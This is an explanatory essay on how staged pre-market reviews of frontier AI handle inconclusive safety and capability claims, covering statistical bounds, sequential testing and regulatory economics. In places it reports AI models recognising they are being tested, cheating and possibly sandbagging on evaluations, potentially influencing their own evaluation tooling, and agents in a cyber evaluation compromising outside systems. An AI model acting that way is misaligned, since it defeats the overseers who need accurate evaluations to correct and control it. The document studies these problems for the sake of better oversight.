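# Inconclusive safety and capability claims in staged pre-market review of AI systems

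## What is an inconclusive claim, and where does it arise in a staged review?

Pre-market review is a check of a product before it reaches users. The maker, an outside body, or a government may carry it out. New drugs and new types of aircraft go through it, and the most capable AI systems go through a looser form. The developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, outside evaluators and government institutes may get a few days with it, and someone then decides whether to release it. In a staged review, each step must end in a decision before the next begins. For example, an AI company might decide whether its own staff may use a new model, and only weeks later decide whether customers may.

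Reviewers check capability claims and safety claims. A capability claim states that a system can or cannot do something, usually something dangerous, such as breaking into a well-protected browser without human help. A safety claim states that a system, with its safeguards and in its planned use, keeps a given risk below a stated level. The level can be a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a system with less than one chance in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. More often the level is a word. The AI company Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour as "low" for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, having earlier said "very low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

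The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be for a claim to count as shown. It is easy to confuse with the level of risk. "One in ten million" is a level of risk, while "with 95% confidence" would be a standard of proof. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, allows the release of a model with "High" capability only once its risks are "sufficiently minimized", without giving a number for either the level of risk or the standard of proof.

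The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence falls short of the standard, as it often does. Suppose a review asks whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. Inconclusive evidence keeps the model off the market if the developer has to show that it can't, but allows its release if a regulator has to show that it can. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the burden on the makers of drugs and medical devices, who must demonstrate safety and efficacy at a series of approval gates. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommended the same for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

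The default outcome is what happens to the product if the reviewer has decided nothing by the deadline. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a US scheme under Executive Order 14409 in which participating developers give the government up to 30 days with certain models before the first outside partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, so the developer may go ahead if that period ends without a finding. The default can favor a firm even when the firm bears the burden of proof. The American drug law of 1938 made firms submit evidence of safety, but *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, points out that the law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse. A firm that had proved little could therefore still sell its drug if the FDA did not refuse in time.

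### Three verdicts

A claim is inconclusive if the available evidence neither substantiates nor refutes it to the standard the review requires. Some fields have a formal verdict for this. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, lists three possible results for a test of whether equipment conforms to a standard: pass, fail and inconclusive. A pass requires positive evidence of conformance, and a fail usually requires a demonstration of non-conformance. A test that produces no evidence either way is inconclusive. The corresponding verdicts in a review of AI claims are substantiated, refuted and inconclusive.

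A small calculation shows how much hangs on this. Take the claim that a model's safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 100 attack requests, and a standard of proof of 95% confidence. A tester sends 100 independent requests and the model refuses all of them. If the true rate were 2 in 100, double what the developer claims, a clean run of that length would still happen about 13% of the time. The data are compatible with any rate up to roughly 3 in 100, so the tester has not substantiated the claim. Nor has anyone refuted it, since not one attack worked. (It would take 299 refusals in a row to meet the standard.)

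The tester can now write either "we found no evidence against the claim" or "the developer has not shown the claim", and both sentences are true of the same hundred refusals. The same model is held back if the developer carries the burden of proof and released if the reviewer carries it.

Testing laboratories meet this problem whenever a reading lands close to a legal limit. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision rule of compliance with specification* (2020), since replaced, counted a reading above the limit as a fail even if the excess was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. If a reading was below the limit by less than the uncertainty, the laboratory might have to repeat the test on better equipment. If the repeat came out the same way, the laboratory could report a pass with a qualifying statement, which kept the doubt on record. The rule could therefore give opposite verdicts on two equally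 inconclusive readings.

The clearest recent case in AI comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic reports its tests of the model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received early versions on January 24 and January 26. It saw no egregious misalignment, meaning serious pursuit of goals the developer did not intend, but the model's outputs repeatedly stated that it was probably being tested. Apollo decided that more testing of that kind would yield little evidence, gave no formal assessment, and asked that its work not be treated as evidence for or against the model. Anthropic released the model in February.

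A reader who takes "saw no egregious misalignment" as a point in the model's favour is treating "not refuted" as "substantiated", a reading Apollo ruled out. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum essay, criticises Anthropic for burying the episode as a procedural footnote. That seems unfair to the disclosure, since Anthropic gave it its own heading and opened it by admitting that the testing was not conclusive. The criticism applies more strongly to the release, which went ahead without the assessment.

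### Why a claim stays open

A claim can remain inconclusive for at least six reasons: nobody tested it, there were too few trials, the results conflict, the test does not measure what is claimed, someone withheld evidence, or time ran out. A reviewer who writes only "inconclusive" leaves out the most useful information, which is whether more work would help.

A longer engagement usually helps when a claim is inconclusive because too little testing was done. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent three working days checking whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research. It found no instance of sabotage, but reported that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, had not tested other pathways to risk, and could not rule out that the model sabotages extremely rarely. More time would allow it to test more scenarios and pathways and run more trials.

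OpenAI's model Astra went through such a cure in August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its rulebook. By September 1, it had run more evaluations, including expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, and it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model meets the threshold. This refuted the claim, left open on August 7, that Astra lacked the capability.

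Extra trials can't settle every claim. To show with 95% confidence that a risk is no higher than one in ten million per year, a reviewer relying only on event-free operation would need about 30 million system-years of it. Claims of that kind have to rest on an argument about how harm could occur, with tests supporting its individual steps.

Conflicting results are harder to judge. In biology, Opus 4.6 beat its predecessor across a suite of tasks but helped participants in a trial slightly less. On autonomy, Anthropic asks whether a model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 exceeded most of the thresholds on short tasks, but none of 16 surveyed employees thought it could do the whole job with current or near-future tools. Some thought it could with powerful enough scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. In one test,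 an experimental scaffold more than doubled the standard scaffold's result.

Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. More work would help if it explained the disagreement, for instance by trying the better scaffold on long tasks, but a larger survey probably would not help.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the test doesn't measure the claim. Apollo had this problem. If a model can tell a test from real use, its good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, however many times the test is run. The UK institute found that Opus 4.6 could pick out which of two conversations was the evaluation 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5.

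A capability test can also be too easy. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in cyber capability. The answers may also have leaked into the training data. OpenAI had that worry about Astra's perfect score on the ExploitBench benchmark, so it built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. All these cases require a different test, which may not exist yet.

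Withheld evidence can be obtained only from someone with the authority to share it. Anthropic cited restricted access to information as one reason it had only a limited understanding of who might misuse a model for biological or chemical weapons and which capabilities would matter to them. More testing by a developer cannot supply that information. Nor can more testing by an outside evaluator make up for a lack of access to a model's training data or to a version without safeguards.

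Time pressure can make evidence less reliable as well as limit how much is collected. Anthropic reported using Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to debug the infrastructure for its own evaluation. The company thought the risk was small in this case but acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tools used to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code they do not fully understand. Extending the deadline allows more results to be collected, but someone still has to recheck the early ones.

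### Which claims come up at which stage

Before training there is no model to test, so claims about its capability are forecasts, and all of them are open in the strict sense. A reviewer can check the conditions in which the model will be trained, above all whether the laboratory can protect the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model) from theft. The licensing scheme in *Certified Safe* would require both a capability forecast and verified security measures before a developer may start training.

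During training, the question is whether the training environment can contain the model. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, regardless of whether it plans to release it. Containment became a practical concern in 2026, when AI agents running one of the company's cyber evaluations compromised systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28 after introducing new security requirements.

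Most capability claims are tested after training, and the first difficulty is establishing which version of the model they concern. Developers save snapshots of a model during training. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including "helpful-only" ones without safety training, and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. It used the highest score that any of them reached. Outsiders often see an early snapshot, as the UK institute did. The institute later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. Without that check, a claim settled for one version remains inconclusive for the version on sale.

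The next stage is internal use, which is easy to overlook because no customer is involved. The model's own conduct matters more here than misuse by strangers, because the model may be working on the company's code and research. The UK institute's sabotage tests simulated this setting, and OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by a model as a danger during internal development as well as after release. If a review controls only the release, internal use can begin while the relevant claims are still unresolved.

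Many developers then give access to a small group of outsiders. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give advanced cybersecurity functions to a few testers first and to more defenders later. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) released a new model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the model was so powerful. When access is split, the claim has to be judged separately for each group, since the evidence may be good enough for vetted security teams but inconclusive for the public.

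At general release, the claim is that the safeguards hold against everyone. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged the risk of severe harm sufficiently minimized, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3. The refusal rate alone was not enough to support that judgment, since Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the requests. The claim also depends on other safeguards, such as classifiers that screen for abuse and monitors that can stop the model mid-task, and on how often all the safeguards fail together.

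### Who runs these reviews today

AI developers mostly set the stages of review themselves. Anthropic (2026) calls its Responsible Scaling Policy, the source of the thresholds for Opus 4.6, a "voluntary framework". Governments get access by agreement. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that five major American laboratories were giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, access to unreleased models (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). The center had completed more than 40 assessments but had no permanent legal standing.

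Some jurisdictions do have binding rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law lets companies design their own risk management, requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and empowers government bodies to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, and the European Union has its AI Act. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for several of these laws, so self-review practices have become part of the law.

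Few of these arrangements name "inconclusive" as an outcome the way ETSI does for telecommunications equipment. The developers' rules depend on whether a model has reached a threshold, and the companies say "cannot rule out" when they do not know. It is harder to tell what the US government's own testing framework provides for, because the White House finalized it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

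## Why do tests of AI systems so often leave a claim unsettled?

Often the tester has run too few trials. Suppose a developer claims that its model, working unaided, completes a simulated network intrusion in under 2% of attempts. A reviewer requires 95% confidence and lets the model try 60 times, and every attempt fails.

If the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The reviewer wants the highest p that would still produce 60 straight failures at least 5% of the time:

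(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The true rate could therefore be more than twice what the developer claims, so the claim remains unsettled. To bring the upper bound down to 2%, the reviewer needs 149 attempts without a success, the smallest n for which 0.98^n is below 0.05. The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success. The exact bound p satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, np is about 3. The rule gives a bound of 5% for 60 attempts and 2% for 150.

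If one of the 60 attempts succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%, and the reviewer would need 236 attempts in total, with no second success, to get it below 2%. One success doesn't refute the claim either, because one in 60 is 1.7%, which is under 2%. Refuting the claim at the same standard would take four successes. The reviewer could have calculated before testing that 60 attempts could refute this claim but never substantiate it, since zero to three successes all leave it open.

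A test can also fail to confirm a true claim. If the claimed ceiling is 2% and the model's real rate is 1%, the model will produce no successes in 149 attempts only 22% of the time. For a developer with such a model to pass four times out of five, a reviewer must plan roughly a thousand attempts and allow about a dozen successes.

Starting with 149 attempts and adding more if the model succeeds once loosens the standard. A model with a true success rate of exactly 2% passes the 149-attempt test 5% of the time. If the reviewer responds to a single success by extending the run to 236 attempts, that model passes about 7.5% of the time. The reviewer has to fix the rule for extensions in advance and account for it in the calculation.

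All of this assumes independent attempts. Sixty runs against one simulated network mostly show how the model does against that network, and another 89 runs don't add a second network. The claim also concerns single attempts, whereas an attacker can retry: at 2% per attempt, a hundred attempts produce at least one success 87% of the time. (Whether 95% is the right standard is a separate matter, which depends on the cost of a wrong decision.)

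### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can in a test. The tester writes good prompts, supplies tools, gives the model enough time, and fixes failures that have little to do with ability, such as answers in the wrong format.

Suppose the model in the intrusion example succeeds 0.5% of the time with the tester's setup, but would succeed 6% of the time for a skilled attacker with better tools. Five successes in a thousand attempts would put the upper bound on the measured rate at about 1%. The claim would then look well supported, but it would be false for the attacker the reviewer is worried about. The extra trials would only make the estimate for the tester's setup more precise. The experimental scaffold in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 showed that gaps of this kind are realistic.

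A tester can look for signs that a test result is misleading, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did with OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Checks like these can rule out particular faults, but they can't show that nobody will later find a better way to use the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR saw signs in its GPT-5 work that models increasingly recognise tests.

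### Tests that models outgrow

A test is saturated when models score so close to the top that the scores no longer separate a capable model from a much more capable one. Saturation can leave claims based on METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, unsettled. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to how long the people took. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails in order to locate that point.

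By early 2026 METR was running short of sufficiently hard tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's interval for the length of tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could do, measured in human working time, ran from 5 to 66 hours, because it is hard to set an upper bound once a model has solved the hardest tasks. This result could not have settled a claim that Opus 4.6 was unable to do tasks that take a person two working days, and neither could running the same tasks again. METR had already expanded its task suite by then, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated too.

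In November METR published results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In the second half of the title, they describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

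Tests often leave a claim unsettled partly because much research work has no answer a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind among METR's new ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues did see improvement on hard-to-score tasks. But people have to grade such tasks, which is slow and leaves room for disagreement, and a claim that a model cannot do AI research unaided depends heavily on them.

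The intrusion claim is false if the model succeeds 3 times in 100, so a reviewer trying to rule out that danger needs tasks that the model almost never completes, and those are the first to run out. The critic Gary Marcus thinks the talk of saturation is overdone. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he pointed out in May 2026 that models had exhausted METR's suite only at the 50% mark, and that a demand for 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of headroom. That is a fair point for someone deciding whether to rely on a model for work, but it is much less help in ruling out a danger.

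Harder tasks are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. With a time horizon of 27 hours, the best public models would already complete 32-hour tasks nearly half the time, so the new test would give a better estimate of what models can do without ruling much out.

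Estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked these times and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a revised pool of tasks cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The doubling time is still more certain than the horizons themselves, which is a problem for reviewers because safety frameworks usually set thresholds for the level of capability rather than its rate of growth.

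### Knowledge in place of ability

Reviewers can't test some dangers directly. They can't, for example, ask a model to help a novice make a biological weapon and see what happens, so developers test something related, most often the model's knowledge. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined what eight AI companies had published about such tests. Automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had done any biological-risk evaluations.

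The tests vary a lot in quality. Ho and Berg rated the Virology Capabilities Test highest. It covers problems in laboratory work that are hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best models had scored higher. In another common test, the model must find errors inserted into public laboratory protocols, though anyone working from the protocol could read the correct version. Models had saturated nearly all the published question sets.

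A low score on a knowledge test is reassuring if the elicitation was good, because someone who can't answer the questions probably can't do the work, but a high score is ambiguous. In the intrusion test, by contrast, one success proves that the model can carry out an intrusion, while a failure may only mean that the tester set the test up badly. In biology, developers have mostly had high scores on knowledge tests, so their results settle little.

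Outsiders often can't judge the remaining evaluations. In one Anthropic trial of planning for weapons acquisition, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant extra risk was five times that, or 125%. Anthropic had published neither the scoring rubric nor the range of possible scores, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a score of 125% was possible. The need to keep dangerous details secret explains some of this, but as Ho and Berg argue, it is hard to see how publishing the range of scores would help an attacker.

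Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but could not rule it out. They wanted trials in physical laboratories to reduce the uncertainty.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that model the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

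The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four of 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of 76 without (6.6%) did. The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

Too few people succeeded for the trial to settle the question, much as 60 attempts are too few in the intrusion example. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial would need around 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

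The secondary results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and more of them reached the next stage at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. A pooled analysis, added after the fact, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer can accurately report that the trial found no significant difference in its main outcome, while a critic can accurately report that novices with models generally got further. The pooled estimate does make a very large effect unlikely for these participants and models, which the question sets could not do.

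Even that conclusion depends on how well the participants used the models. They had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since more practised users might get more out of the same models. Models have also changed since the trial ended in August 2025. The paper appeared the following February, so a reviewer looking at a new model in December 2026 has evidence about systems well over a year old.

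### Results that do not carry over to use

A safeguard can work in a test but make no difference afterwards. The clearest example comes from AI Airlock, a programme run by the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), in which the regulator and developers of medical AI try out how existing rules apply to real products. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products, including TORTUS, which turns speech in a consultation into clinical notes.

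The TORTUS study tested two safety mechanisms, first in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run under real-world conditions. One removes invented content from the notes, and it worked in both settings. The other blocks hostile prompts meant to manipulate the system. It significantly reduced "scope drift" (output beyond the product's intended purpose) in the virtual tests but had no significant effect in the shadow run, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the system.

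The second mechanism might still well work if someone attacked the system, and the shadow run has little bearing on that. But the virtual test could not support a claim about ordinary use, where scope drift had other causes. Drift was common, with out-of-scope material in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and 20% with them. MHRA concluded that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently replicate real-world performance and that developers should plan from the outset for monitoring after release.

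Human review is another safeguard that may work better during a test than in ordinary use. TORTUS had a precision score of 0.989 in real use, high enough that workshop participants expected clinicians to check its notes less carefully over time. If they are right, a test in the first month would measure human review while clinicians were still checking carefully.

AI systems can also perform worse in real use than in capability tests. METR has acknowledged that its tasks differ from ordinary work in several ways. A computer can score all of them, none involves other autonomous agents, and few require the model to conserve a limited resource or penalise it for mistakes. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses these differences as part of its case against METR's measure.

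OpenAI's internal figures suggest that such differences matter. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half...* reports that by October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On METR's tests, the best public models have a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes figures like these as evidence that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

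The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated success on whatever its researchers happened to be working on, and the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing software that serves models to users. It also isn't obvious that a reviewer should discount a dangerous-capability test by the same amount. Agents do badly at messy work with unstated standards, but an intrusion has a checkable result, which is whether the attacker got in. METR's tasks may be the better guide for that kind of claim.

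### What more time would fix

Some of these faults take only days to fix. If the intrusion test runs quickly, the reviewer can add 89 attempts to the first 60, try a second scaffold, or use several simulated networks instead of one. A willing developer can supply a missing rubric or explain a threshold in an afternoon.

Other tests take months. Twenty specialists working full time would need about a month just to provide the 3,200 hours of human timings for a new set of long tasks. A physical trial with several hundred novices takes eight weeks in the laboratory, plus time for recruitment and analysis, and a shadow run can only take place alongside a real deployment. Models keep improving in the meantime. At METR's current doubling time, the best models would handle tasks about three times as long by the end of a six-month study, so the developer may have replaced the tested model before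 the study settles the claim.

The remaining faults need new science. No accepted method can put an upper bound on what the best possible elicitation would get out of a model, or turn a score on a virology test into the probability that a novice succeeds in a real laboratory. Testers also cannot yet verify in general that a model behaves the same way outside a test as in it. Extending the deadline does little for claims that depend on solving these problems, and a reviewer may wait years for evidence that settles them.

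## How should a reviewer decide when the evidence settles nothing?

Long before anyone reviewed AI systems, factory inspectors had to accept or reject batches of goods based on samples that often didn't settle the question. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig worked out schemes in 1929 in which inspectors took a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. Abraham Wald extended this idea in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation in his test, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or observes again.

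### Wald's test and the deadline

Suppose a developer says that its safeguards let through 1% of attack requests, and the reviewer wants to block the release if they let through 5%. The reviewer first chooses two error risks: a, the chance of rejecting the claim when the true rate is 1%, and b, the chance of accepting it when the true rate is 5%. Statistics can't determine what these risks should be. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald left it to the investigator to decide which risks were acceptable.

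After each request, the reviewer computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 5%, divided by their probability if it is 1%. The rule is then:

- reject the claim if the ratio reaches (1 − b)/a
- accept the claim if the ratio falls to b/(1 − a)
- keep testing while the ratio lies in between

The upper boundary follows from a short argument. Call it A. Any run of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable at 5% as at 1%. The test ends in rejection with probability 1 − b at 5% and with probability a at 1%, so 1 − b must be at least A times a, and A can be at most (1 − b)/a. The same argument with the roles swapped gives the lower boundary. (Both are slight approximations, because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it.)

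With a at 10% and b at 5%, the boundaries are 9.5 and 1/18. Each request that gets through multiplies the ratio by 5, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the model refuses everything, the reviewer can accept the claim after 71 requests. One leak raises that to 111. If two of the first 25 requests get through, the reviewer can reject the claim. A test with a fixed number of requests would need 153 to achieve the same two risks, whereas Wald's test takes about 100 on average if the developer is right, and fewer if the rate is 5%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same risks needs fewer observations on average.

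The saving depends on the reviewer being free to continue testing. If the review ends after 100 requests, there is a 46% chance, even when the true rate is exactly 1%, that the ratio is still between the boundaries, with one, two or three leaks. One leak in 100 requests is about 12 times as probable at 1% as at 5%, while three leaks favor 5% by a little over two to one. Although these results point in opposite directions, Wald's rule is to keep testing in both cases, which the reviewer can no longer do.

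The reviewer therefore has to draw a line inside the "keep testing" region. If one or two leaks count as a pass, the chance of accepting a safeguard that lets through 5% rises from the intended 5% to about 12%. If only a single leak counts as a pass, the chance of rejecting one that lets through 1% rises from the intended 10% to about 25%. No line keeps both risks at their intended levels, so the reviewer has to decide which mistake is worse.

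### What a wrong decision costs

Let p be the chance that the claim is false, H the harm if it is false and the product goes out anyway, and D the cost of a delay that settles the matter. D counts only if the claim is true, since users then wait for a product they could safely have had. If the claim is false, the delay has kept nothing from them that they should have had. The expected losses are:

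release now: p × H

wait: (1 − p) × D

Let p be the probability that the claim is false, H the harm from approving the system if it is false, and D the loss from delay if it is true. Waiting is better when pH is larger than (1 − p)D, or equivalently when p is larger than D/(H + D). H and D can be in money or lives, as long as both use the same unit. If H is 100 and D is 2, the break-even value of p is 2/102, or about 2%. A reviewer who is 97% sure that the claim is true should still wait, because the remaining 3% chance that it is false is above the break-even value.

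That answer is demanding because it depends on three numbers that a reviewer rarely knows. People may disagree widely about p even when they agree on every test result. In the review that ended with one leak in 100 requests, a reviewer who began with a 10% chance that the safeguards had a 5% leak rate ends with a 0.9% chance, and should release. Another who began at 50% ends at 7.8%, and should wait. More argument about the test results won't settle their disagreement, because it comes from what they believed beforehand.

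The formula does narrow the dispute, because reviewers only need to agree on which side of the break-even p falls. If the same two people had begun at 5% and 15%, both would have ended below 2% and could have released the model while still disagreeing about p.

H is harder to estimate, especially when nobody can undo the harm. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, so H covers only the damage done before someone notices. A developer that publishes the weights can't recall them, so H must include any damage that anyone later does with them. Release also gives up the chance to act on better evidence next month, which a delay usually preserves, so a reviewer should increase H to account for that loss.

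Then there is the assumption that the delay settles the matter. Let s be the chance that it does, and suppose that the reviewer will release the product anyway if it doesn't. Waiting now prevents only a share s of the expected harm, so it is worth it when s × pH is larger than (1 − p)D. The break-even becomes D/(sH + D). With D fixed at 2, it moves a long way:

| Harm H | Break-even if the test is sure to settle the matter | Break-even if it has one chance in four |
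|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 44% |
| 100 | 2% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 0.08% |

This is why the reason a claim is open matters. OpenAI settled its open claim about Astra's cyber capability in less than four weeks, so s was high and a short delay was easy to justify. When Apollo Research stopped testing Opus 4.6, it in effect judged that s was close to zero for more tests of the same kind. As s approaches zero, the break-even approaches 100%, and waiting for that test makes no sense, however great the danger.

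If no available test will help, the reviewer still has to choose between releasing the product and refusing it, and refusing a sound product loses more than a short delay does. Suppose that loss is 50. By the same reasoning as before, refusal is better than release only if p is above 50/150, or 33%. If p is 20% and the test has a one in four chance of working, the reviewer should run the test and then release the product if the result is inconclusive. Many people would balk at releasing a product with a 20% chance of being dangerous. They probably think the harm is worse than twice the value of the product, in which case they should use a higher H.

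### What the developer and the reviewer each stand to lose

So far one person has borne all the costs and made all the decisions. In a real review, the developer pays for much of the research and profits from release, while the reviewer decides. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, split Wald's single tester into these two roles. Their "informer" pays for research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. Their "evaluator" gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research. Both see all the results.

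Suppose first that the informer may ask for approval only once and the evaluator must then say yes or no. The informer stops researching when the evaluator is indifferent between approving and rejecting. If the evaluator gains 2 from approving a good product and loses 100 from approving a bad one, that point is a 2% chance that the product is bad, the same break-even as above. The evaluator is then no better off on average than with no research. The share of bad products the evaluator approves depends on the stakes. If half of all products are good and research costs nothing, the evaluator approves every good product and one in 50 of the bad ones. If the evaluator loses only 10 from a bad product, it approves one in five of the bad ones.

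An evaluator who can send the informer back for more evidence will demand more, since the informer pays for it. That reduces bad approvals, but it also makes the informer give up sooner on products that look doubtful, including some good ones. The evaluator does better by fixing the standard before the research begins and setting it somewhat lower than they would insist on later. The informer also gains, because approval becomes more likely. But the standard is hard to keep to, because the evaluator will want more evidence once the results are in.

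The best arrangement for society depends on what research and delay cost. If both are free, an evaluator who fixes the standard in advance reaches the ideal result of no bad approvals or wrongful rejections. Henry and Ottaviani find that once research or delay is costly enough, the single take-it-or-leave-it request does better, even though the informer controls the evidence. This is because an evaluator who sets the standard ignores what the informer spends and what it gains from approval, and so asks for too much evidence.

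That finding supports developer-led review of AI less than it may seem to. The model's measure of social welfare includes only the informer and the evaluator, so harm to anyone else counts only if the evaluator counts it. The model also assumes that research always brings the truth a little closer, which is false for a test that doesn't measure the claim. Finally, it assumes that results are public. Henry and Ottaviani note that the outcome would be the same if the informer saw the results privately and disclosed them in verifiable form, but only if the evaluator could observe how long the research lasted. A reviewer who relies on a developer's own tests therefore needs to know how many tests the developer ran as well as their results.

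Developers often know more about their product than the reviewer does before any formal test. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a firm with this advantage, which can submit its product, withdraw it, or run up to two public experiments first. In the model, the regulator can deter the worst products but can't screen out those just below its standard, because their makers submit alongside the makers of slightly better ones. The average quality of the products it approves is often exactly the minimum it would accept.

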